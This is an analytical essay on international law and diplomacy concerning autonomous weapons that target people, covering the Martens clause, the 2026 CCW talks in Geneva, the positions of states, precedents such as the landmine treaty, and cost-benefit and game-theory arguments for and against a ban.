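One rule of international law, the Martens clause, seems to make public opinion count directly. Under the version in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed the original clause as a compromise at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, when governments could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Treaties have repeated versions of it ever since.

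Human Rights Watch and other campaigners have used the clause against autonomous weapons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.
2. Where treaties are silent, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people.
3. Public conscience condemns killing by machines without human control.
4. So such killing is unlawful, or at least governments ought to ban it.

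Lawyers who reject step 1 say that the law already covers autonomous weapons, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, including new ones. Others dispute how much step 2 can do. On a narrow reading, the clause only stops a government from arguing that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed. On a broader one, conscience can itself make a weapon unlawful. The International Court of Justice did not settle this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It praised the clause as an effective way of dealing with new military technology, but could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. Decades of public horror at nuclear weapons did not settle that question, so a 61 per cent poll result is unlikely to settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

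Step 3 depends on what a conscience is. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous*, think the clause gives the public a say, but warn that a poll's design can bias the answers. A person who would accept the weapons only if they saved lives isn't confused, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold a similar view, although critics say that an opinion which shifts when a poll mentions protecting troops can't be a dictate of anything. Since nobody has shown that the weapons do save lives, her opposition for now is a reasonable response to the evidence. But it can't support a permanent prohibition, because she would withdraw it if the evidence changed. Only people who would object whatever the results have the kind of conscience step 3 requires, and the polls don't measure well how many of them there are.

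Even a firm and nearly unanimous public can be wrong. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. The laws of war exist partly to protect people whom the enemy public hates, so they would do little good if a majority could vote that protection away. A majority that favours restraint can also be wrong. If autonomous weapons spared civilians, public dislike of robots would be a poor reason to let more civilians die.

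None of the cross-national surveys described here included people in Ukraine or Sudan. A poll asking residents of Kherson whether they would rather live under piloted or autonomous drones would be more informative than another global average.

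## What rules have governments proposed, and where do the talks stand?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade, but in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it will be legally binding. Most of these states want binding rules, but Russia and the United States resisted, and in these talks one objection is enough to block a decision. Neither of the texts adopted in 2026 contains the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

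### How one state can stop the other 127

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, are in five attached protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol.

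The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal with 127 supporters fails if one state objects. A state can also block a meeting's agenda, the instructions to the experts who draft a text, or a single verb. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a paragraph could survive two years of discussion and still be cut on the last night.

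Singapore gave the best defence of deciding by consensus in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. Consensus keeps those states in the talks, but it also lets them limit what the other states can agree to.

Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which offers a partial way around the need for consensus. A majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, but the conference must adopt the protocol the way states adopted the convention, by consensus. A majority could therefore probably force negotiations but not adopt a protocol without consensus.

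Much of the dispute has been over the wording of mandates. In 2021 the parties told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", wording that Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty, called ambiguous. In 2023 they asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any agreed document, binding or not.

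### Three proposals

The ICRC proposes banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting the rest. The first kind is weapons that target people. Its August 2026 wording includes any weapon whose target profile "represents one or more persons", such as a drone that recognises a soldier in a picture taken from far away. The second kind is weapons whose effects their users can't predict.

Armies could use the remaining weapons only within limits on area and time, and only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a bus carrying troops. An army may lawfully attack it during that journey, but the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

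Many governments prefer the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The ICRC's proposal also has two tiers, and the main disagreement is about which weapons to prohibit. Governments usually want to prohibit only weapons that no army could use lawfully, for example because it could not limit their effects. A drone that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians and recognise surrender would then be legal under certain conditions. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit that drone however well it worked.

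The third position is that existing law suffices, so governments need only apply the rules they have, perhaps with a document explaining how.

| | ICRC | Usual two-tier approach | Existing law suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Banned | Legal if an army can use them lawfully | Legal if an army can use them lawfully |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Banned | Usually banned | No new ban, but indiscriminate attacks are already illegal |
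| Other autonomous weapons | Only against objects military by nature, within limits | Rules on human control, testing and accountability | Each state decides how to comply |
| Legal form | Binding protocol | Usually a binding protocol | None, or guidance |

### What governments want, and why

Governments set out their positions in September, the week after the expert group finished its work. Russia argued for the third position. It said human control helps ensure armies obey the law, but that the forms of control "should be left up to states to decide". It also claimed, without offering evidence, that the weapons could reduce harm.

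The United States praised the experts' text and asked for more time. It wanted a mandate lasting several years, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. It spoke of developing an instrument but did not say it should be binding. Its case that the weapons could help civilians is older and more detailed than Russia's. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States argued that autonomy could make strikes more accurate, help commanders see where civilians are, and let munitions destroy or disarm themselves if they miss their target. These are real benefits, but most of them don't require a machine to choose which person to kill. The ICRC's proposed ban would allow a shell that disarms itself, for example.

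India worried that new rules might hold back legitimate research. It asked governments to avoid stigmatising new technology and to remember that countries face different threats, and it wanted the experts to keep deliberating. Israel said only that it was ready for more discussion and that the text did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument.

China supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not ask for a treaty. It had sounded more ambitious in the past, but in a 2022 paper it defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. One of their features was that nobody could stop them once they had started, so the definition would not cover a drone with an off switch.

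Ukraine did not speak in this debate, although it may have more experience with these weapons than any other country except Russia. Its official position is that it fields none. In 2025 it moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because Russia, which never joined, was using them. It would presumably be just as wary of banning autonomous weapons if Russia could ignore the ban.

Britain, France and Germany stood between the two camps. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the experts' results and could "command broad support", but did not call for a treaty. France supports the two-tier approach and said the mandate could be to negotiate, but offered to work on whatever everyone could accept. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" but did not say whether it should be binding. France, Germany, Belgium and Singapore had also written a paper setting out the options.

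The treaty's supporters were much less patient. Austria said another round of discussion would not settle anything the last one had left open. Brazil and Ireland ruled out simply renewing the experts' old mandate. Norway argued that governments should resolve the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of treating them as a reason not to start. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. South Africa also wanted negotiations but, like India, warned against moving them to another forum.

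By the summer, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, a narrow majority of the 128. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces that support back to a statement Brazil gave for 42 countries in September 2025. A year later Brazil spoke for 47, and Algeria made a similar statement for the African parties. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published in the middle of the November conference, is a separate count, because a state can want binding rules without endorsing a particular draft. Both counts come from the campaign's side, but Ireland's delegate also said in open session that a majority of the parties had called for negotiations.

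### The Pentagon's own rule

American policy is stricter than the American position in Geneva might suggest. Directive 3000.09, issued by the Department of Defense in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't define the appropriate level of judgment or ban weapons that target people.

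The exceptions to that review distinguish between people and objects, a distinction that is also important to the ICRC. A supervised system that defends a base or a ship against a sudden attack can skip the review if it fires at "materiel targets", such as incoming missiles, but not if it fires at people. The directive thus treats targeting people as more serious than targeting objects, but officials can still approve it.

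The 2023 US directive may change. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch from China's state news agency about a *Washington Post* investigation, says that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September. According to the dispatch, several of the directive's provisions resemble ones that American diplomats had just helped remove from the experts' text in Geneva. The diplomats may have been reluctant to commit internationally to rules their own government was reconsidering, though nobody has produced a document that shows this.

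### What the experts kept in September, and what they cut

The expert group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had circulated a draft report in July, which the ICRC considered strong enough to start negotiations. The draft required human judgement and control and described how armies should exercise them. It prohibited using weapons whose effects an attacker could not anticipate and limit. It also called for the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable (so that investigators can reconstruct what happened) and explainable. The ICRC also asked for a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The draft contained neither, although the second had appeared in it earlier.

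On 3 September the chair presented a shorter version. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties states already had, so the chair dropped the paragraph. He also said some governments objected to other terms because the laws of war contain no agreed definition of them. These terms probably included predictability and explainability. Switzerland called this version the minimum it could accept and warned against further cuts.

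*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises the *Post*'s finding that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text during the final 15 hours and made further cuts. They removed the demand for "predictable and reliable" operation, the references to ethics, and a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI. The Chinese dispatch adds that this happened in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. Each of the two countries reportedly brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

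All these details come from one investigation, which relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the newspaper had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The public record supports much of the investigation. Austria complained the following week that "a few delegations" had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, though it didn't name them. Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba listed many of the same losses. The United States told the meeting that the group had run out of time on several questions, including when armies should review a weapon again after modifying it.

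The table shows what became of the main ethical arguments in the text that the group adopted.

| Argument | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| People should exercise judgement over the use of force | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
| Someone must answer for what the weapon does | Kept: accountability can't pass to a machine |
| Software may misjudge some groups of people | Kept, as a call to reduce bias |
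| Nobody should use a weapon they can't predict or explain | Cut |
| Ethics should guide armies as well as law | Cut |
| A human should authorise important changes to a weapon's targets | Left out |
| Machines should not target people at all | Missing from the July draft, and not added |

The text keeps human judgement, and in the chair's summary its purpose is to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. This addresses the fear that machines will make unlawful mistakes, but Asaro and Heyns want a human being to consider the victim even if the machine would have obeyed the law perfectly. The text does not support their argument, and the deleted references to ethics were the most obvious place to include it.

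The loss of predictability matters more to people who care mainly about results. A commander who activates a drone over a belt of trees can judge the attack in advance only if she knows roughly what the drone will do. But Panama pointed out that the text isn't binding and can't weaken existing law, so indiscriminate attacks remain illegal. The loss does set back a future treaty, because its supporters will have to win these points again.

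In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and said they addressed a broad range of the issues the group had worked on since it began. The United States singled out the agreed description of the weapons, which it said the group had long been unable to reach. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) judged the report "significantly watered down" but thought it left room for progress in November. Germany's delegate said that after a few nights' rest he found it excellent, given how easily the talks could have collapsed.

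### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. No state has a veto there, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding. They do give some idea of which arguments most governments will endorse. Resolution 80/57, from 2025, warns that conflicts could start and escalate more easily and that the weapons could reach armed groups. It also says that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". This is a cautious version of the optimists' case, though the claim is about emerging technologies in general.

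The parties to the convention then met in Geneva on 16 November for their Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. The most detailed account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He favours a treaty, and parts of his account describe closed meetings. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. The proposal then shrank:

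1. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night, this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
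4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold thinks the United States also got what it wanted, but the objections he describes from the last hours came from Russia.

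The conference ended on 21 November. Under the mandate it adopted, states will meet in March and August 2027 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The mandate doesn't specify whether the instrument will be a treaty or what it should prohibit.

Campaigners were scathing about the outcome. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. The political theorist Elke Schwarz called it a "damp squib". Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

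The removal of "negotiate" from the mandate may matter less than the anger over it suggests. Even a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus" would have let Russia or the United States block the treaty at the end. The new mandate also asks for an instrument, while the old one asked only for elements of one. A mandate that leaves the instrument's legal status open can still lead to binding rules. In 2002 the parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" of undecided status on unexploded munitions left behind by war, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But that mandate did include the word "negotiate", and Russia has just spent a week objecting strongly to it.

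Supporters could instead leave the talks. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere, where a majority could write a treaty without Russia's consent. They could then restore predictability, ethics and the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. It is unclear whether such a treaty would restrain the armies that are building these weapons.

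## Would a ban on weapons that target people do more good than the alternatives?

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably do more good than the alternatives if the main military powers joined it and reviewed it as the software improved. If they stayed out, it would do less good, though the landmine treaty suggests it would still do some. A ban would be hard to police because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software. It could also lead to more civilian deaths if machines became better than soldiers at recognising lawful targets.

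### Four options

If governments don't agree on new rules, the laws of war will still forbid indiscriminate attacks, but each army will decide for itself how much testing and control is enough.

A second option is national testing and legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), the philosopher Maciek Zając opposes a ban on all autonomous weapons but says no army should deploy one until it has passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions. He suspects that many designs built with machine learning will fail, perhaps all of them for a time, and that arms companies and armies may then press for lower standards. Legal reviewers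 work for the government that wants the weapon and needn't publish their findings, and the next software update may make their approval out of date.

Governments could instead agree on binding limits on use. A treaty might allow anti-personnel autonomous weapons only for a few minutes at a time, in small areas without civilians. That would permit a short attack on a trench line but forbid a week-long search of a city. However, an army that already owns the weapons might stretch the limits when it is losing. Under rules agreed in 1936, submarines had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany abandoned those rules early in the Second World War, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

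The fourth option is the ban that the ICRC proposes, which would still let armies use autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles.

| | If machines harm civilians more than soldiers do | If machines become safer than soldiers | How an army could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | Nothing new stops armies using them | Armies can use them at once | It needn't |
| National review | Careful governments reject them | Careful governments approve them | Lower the pass mark |
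| Limits on use | Less harm where armies respect the limits | Armies can use them in some places | Stretch the limits in wartime |
| Ban | Least harm if armies comply | Civilians lose the benefit until governments lift the ban | Load different software |

### Blinding lasers, landmines and poison gas

In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had offered one for sale that year, and the Pentagon was developing others, but no army is known to have used them widely since. The ban was easy for armies to accept because they could still shoot enemy soldiers and use lasers to dazzle them temporarily or measure distances, and they didn't want their own soldiers blinded. Anti-personnel autonomous weapons look much more useful than blinding lasers, at least where jamming grounds piloted drones. Still, the laser ban shows the value of acting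 before armies have built their tactics around a weapon, and Russia's and Ukraine's tests suggest that little time is left to do that for autonomous drones.

In Geneva in 1996, the parties to the CCW agreed only to limit how armies used landmines, for example by requiring fences around some minefields. Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty banning them completely, outside the CCW, and 122 governments signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

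Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 9 a day in 2013, but they have risen since. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, or about 19 a day, and that about 84 per cent were civilians. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, accounted for half of the casualties. The ICBL (2025), the campaign that compiles these figures, blamed the 2024 increase largely on mines in countries at war, particularly those outside the treaty. The figures are only a rough guide to the treaty's effect, because they also depend on how many wars there are and how thoroughly people count casualties.

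The Mine Ban Treaty seems to have restrained even the United States, which refused to sign it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States stopped producing anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and supplied them only to Ukraine, in 2024. But that restraint was easy to reverse. *Understanding landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobby group FCNL, reports that a December 2025 Pentagon memo lifted the general prohibition on using them.

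ABC News reports that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine ban treaty, citing the security situation in their region. Ukraine has suspended its obligations, which the treaty doesn't allow. All six countries border Russia, and they would have the same reason to leave a ban on autonomous weapons. They might have a stronger one, since a drone that finds infantry by itself may be more useful to a small army than a mine. Campaigners may also find it harder to build support for a ban on drones, because mines maim children long after a war has ended, while most exploding drones do their harm on the day they're launched.

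The ban on chemical weapons is the best precedent for inspection. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession too. Inspectors visit factories and storage sites, and by July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes. Some governments still cheat. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Gas is also a poor weapon against troops with masks, so most armies gave up little. Inspectors could not verify a ban on autonomous weapons in the same way, because there would be no comparable substance to weigh and see destroyed.

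### What would an inspector look for?

An army could turn 10,000 piloted drones into autonomous ones overnight by updating their software, and an inspector who visited the depot the next day would see no difference.

Looking for the underlying technology wouldn't help her much either. As *Warfare* points out, military and civilian products use very similar computer vision, though the training data may differ. A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians too. She could ask to read the drones' code, but the army would refuse, because an enemy who knew the code could learn to fool it. Even if the army agreed, it could show her one version and load another in wartime.

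Inspectors might do better by examining attacks after they happen. In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. For each attack, the army records what the operator saw, the command she gave and the time.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash, which changes if anybody later edits the record.
3. The army sends only the hash to an inspection body, so its tactics stay secret.
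4. If a suspicious attack comes to light, inspectors ask for the full record and check it against the hash.

The hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the army sent it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the army recorded every attack. Still, an army that couldn't produce a matching record for a suspicious strike would have to explain why. Wreckage can also provide evidence. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's recognition code because the Russians hadn't encrypted it, though an army breaking a treaty would probably avoid that mistake.

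A ban can work despite weak verification. The laser protocol has no inspectors, and the landmine treaty relies mainly on members' own reports. Inspection matters more when an army could gain a lot by cheating.

### The restraint dilemma

Suppose two hostile armies each decide whether to use autonomous weapons that target people. In the table, higher numbers are better, and army A's result comes first. The numbers are invented.

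| | B refrains | B uses them |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A uses them | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each army gains a point by using the weapons, whatever the other does. So both use them and end up with 2, though both could have had 3 if neither had used them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to refrain doesn't solve it, because each army gains by breaking the promise.

Stigma can make refraining the better choice. Suppose it lowers the value of using the weapons by *s*, because the army loses allies, faces sanctions and finds that suppliers refuse to sell to it. Using them then gives A either 4 − *s* or 2 − *s*. If *s* is greater than 1, A does better by refraining whatever B does, but if *s* is only 0.5, A still does better by using them.

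Stigma may also apply only to the army that uses the weapons first. Many governments that signed the 1925 gas protocol reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Under such a rule, if *s* is above 1, A does better to refrain if it expects B to refrain, and to use the weapons if it expects B to use them. The armies can then end up with 3 each if they trust each other to refrain, or 2 each if they don't.

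Reciprocity works even without stigma if the armies face each other repeatedly. Let *d* be the chance that the contest continues for another round, say another month. Let *q* be the chance that an army notices the other's cheating in a given month, after which both use the weapons for good. If both refrain throughout, each can expect a total of 3 ÷ (1 − *d*). A cheat gets 4 a month until the other side notices and 2 a month afterwards, so its expected total V satisfies:

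V = 4 + *d* × [*q* × 2 ÷ (1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*) × V]

Solving for V and comparing the two totals, refraining is at least as good as cheating when:

*d* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + *q*)

If an army always notices cheating, restraint can last as long as the contest's chance of continuing each month, *d*, is at least 50 per cent. If it notices only one time in four, *d* must be at least 80 per cent. Restraint is therefore still possible with poor verification, but fragile. An army that expects to collapse within weeks has a low *d*, so the threat of later retaliation won't restrain it.

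Reciprocity helps explain why armies in Europe didn't use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, when each side feared the other would retaliate with gas. Italy had gassed Ethiopians a few years earlier, and Japan used gas in China, against enemies who couldn't retaliate with gas. Reciprocity would give just as little protection to a militia without drones.

The ease of changing software could also make a ban more stable. If one army cheats, another that has already written and tested its own targeting software can load it within days, so the cheat's advantage may not last. A ban on use alone may therefore be more stable than one that also covers research, although the research makes cheating easier.

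There is no dilemma if both armies would rather use the weapons than have both sides refrain. An army as short of soldiers as Ukraine's might have that preference. But civilians aren't players in this game, and an outcome that suits both armies may be terrible for them.

### Who has to prove what?

Zając thinks the debate has stalled partly because nobody has settled who must prove what, and he divides the burden of proof between the two sides. People who want to use autonomous weapons must show that the weapons can obey the laws of war, which is hard to show for any particular design. But campaigners often claim that no autonomous weapon could ever obey those laws, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. Zając's counterexample is an uncrewed fighter that attacks enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. There are no bystanders in that airspace, and he argues that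 the crew of a modern fighter has no practical way to surrender except by bailing out.

On every other objection, Zając puts the burden on those who want a ban. A government has a duty to defend its citizens, whose human rights depend on its ability to do so. Giving up a powerful weapon would expose Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to a serious risk, so the reasons for asking them to do it must rest on values as widely shared as national defence. He grants that the fear of more wars, terrorism and tyranny meets this standard. But he thinks a universal ban is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop terrorists and tyrants, who already break the law. He also doesn't see how a democracy's sophisticated weapons would cause others to build crude ones. He concludes that advocates of a ban haven't met their burden yet, though he says narrower criticisms are stronger.

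A ban on weapons that target people is narrower and wouldn't cover Zając's fighter, which looks for aircraft. Zając accepts that supporters of the weapons haven't yet shown that particular designs comply, especially in harder environments, which surely include villages and woods with infantry in them. So by his own division, the burden of proof for now lies with whoever wants to use such a weapon against people. He has favoured a temporary moratorium on using anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

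His argument about terrorists is only partly convincing. Governments restrict machine guns even though murder is already illegal, because fewer guns in circulation means fewer for murderers to get. A ban could likewise keep ready-made weapons out of arsenals from which armed groups might steal or buy them, but it would do little about homemade ones. *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other kind of mine, 25 years after the treaty came into force. Drones built from shop parts would be just as hard to stop.

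Much also depends on Zając's assumption that autonomy will bring a military advantage at least as great as drones did. He may be right, but if terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable already get most attacks past jammers, a government would give up much less by accepting the ban, and the ban's advocates would not need as strong a case.

Supporters of a ban can also reply that proof will come too late, because by the time anyone has counted the dead, armies will have trained with the weapons and made thousands of copies of the software that nobody can recall. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva expert group, made a similar point about waiting for rules in Le Poidevin (2026), *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*: "We will be overtaken by technological developments." Governments banned blinding lasers without waiting for evidence of how many soldiers the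 lasers would blind.

But precaution can also be a reason to avoid a ban, since a ban might lead to more deaths. *Warfare* adds that a technology is hard to regulate when it may look very different in five years. So we need to compare the harm of wrongly banning these weapons with the harm of wrongly allowing them.

### Civilian lives that a ban could cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weapons will turn out to be either safer than soldiers, saving 1,000 civilians a year, or more dangerous, killing 1,000 more. If governments ban safer weapons and take four years to notice and lift the ban, they forfeit 4,000 lives. If they allow dangerous weapons and can't get rid of them for 20 years, they lose 20,000. Let *p* be the chance that the weapons turn out safer. The ban costs fewer lives on average when:

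4,000 × *p* < 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

This holds if *p* is below about 83 per cent, so even someone who thought the weapons would probably be safer could support a temporary ban. If lifting the ban took 20 years instead of four, *p* would have to be below 50 per cent. A treaty with a fixed review date, and a test that would count as evidence, is therefore much easier to defend than a permanent one. People who think it is wrong for machines to kill, however few civilians die, would not accept a review clause.

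A ban would sacrifice fewer of the lives that autonomous weapons could save than it first appears, because armies could still use the same software to advise soldiers or block their mistakes. Those lives would be lost mainly where jamming cuts off the human operator or events move too fast for a person to decide.

A more serious worry is that careful armies, whose machines would probably have been the safest, are the most likely to obey a ban, while careless armies would carry on. In the worst case, the ban would give up most of the benefit of these weapons and prevent little of the harm. Stigma, sanctions and controls on parts might restrain some careless armies, but a treaty that only careful armies join would do much good only if it influenced outsiders.

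### A treaty without the main producers

The November conference in Geneva set no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so governments that want a ban may write one elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compares this with the "Oslo Process", through which willing governments banned cluster munitions in 2008. In Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, he says a similar process would depend on what the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce and on whether the majority is willing to leave. The campaigners at Stop Killer Robots seem less patient. Their *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that starting negotiations matters more than where they happen, and that willing states should go ahead even if others refuse.

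One objection is that such a treaty would bind only the countries that weren't going to build the weapons anyway. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites two European Union diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel joined Russia and the United States in resisting binding rules in November. But Britain, Japan and Turkey all belong to the landmine treaty, so some of these governments might join a ban later, or at least buy fewer of the weapons.

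The ban on cluster munitions also influenced non-members for a while. The United States never joined the treaty, but the American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania left the treaty. Outside pressure seems to work much better on arms companies and governments at peace than on governments that fear invasion.

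Finland and Poland are unlikely to give up autonomous drones while Russia keeps them. A treaty could allow for this by letting members use the weapons against an enemy who used them first, much as governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas in 1925. More governments might then join, but their armies would have to keep the weapons ready, and the ban would have the least effect in the wars where it was most needed.

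Writing a ban elsewhere needn't end the talks in Geneva. The United States, Russia, China and India rejected the complete ban on landmines, but all four accepted the weaker limits that CCW members had agreed in 1996, and those limits still bind them.
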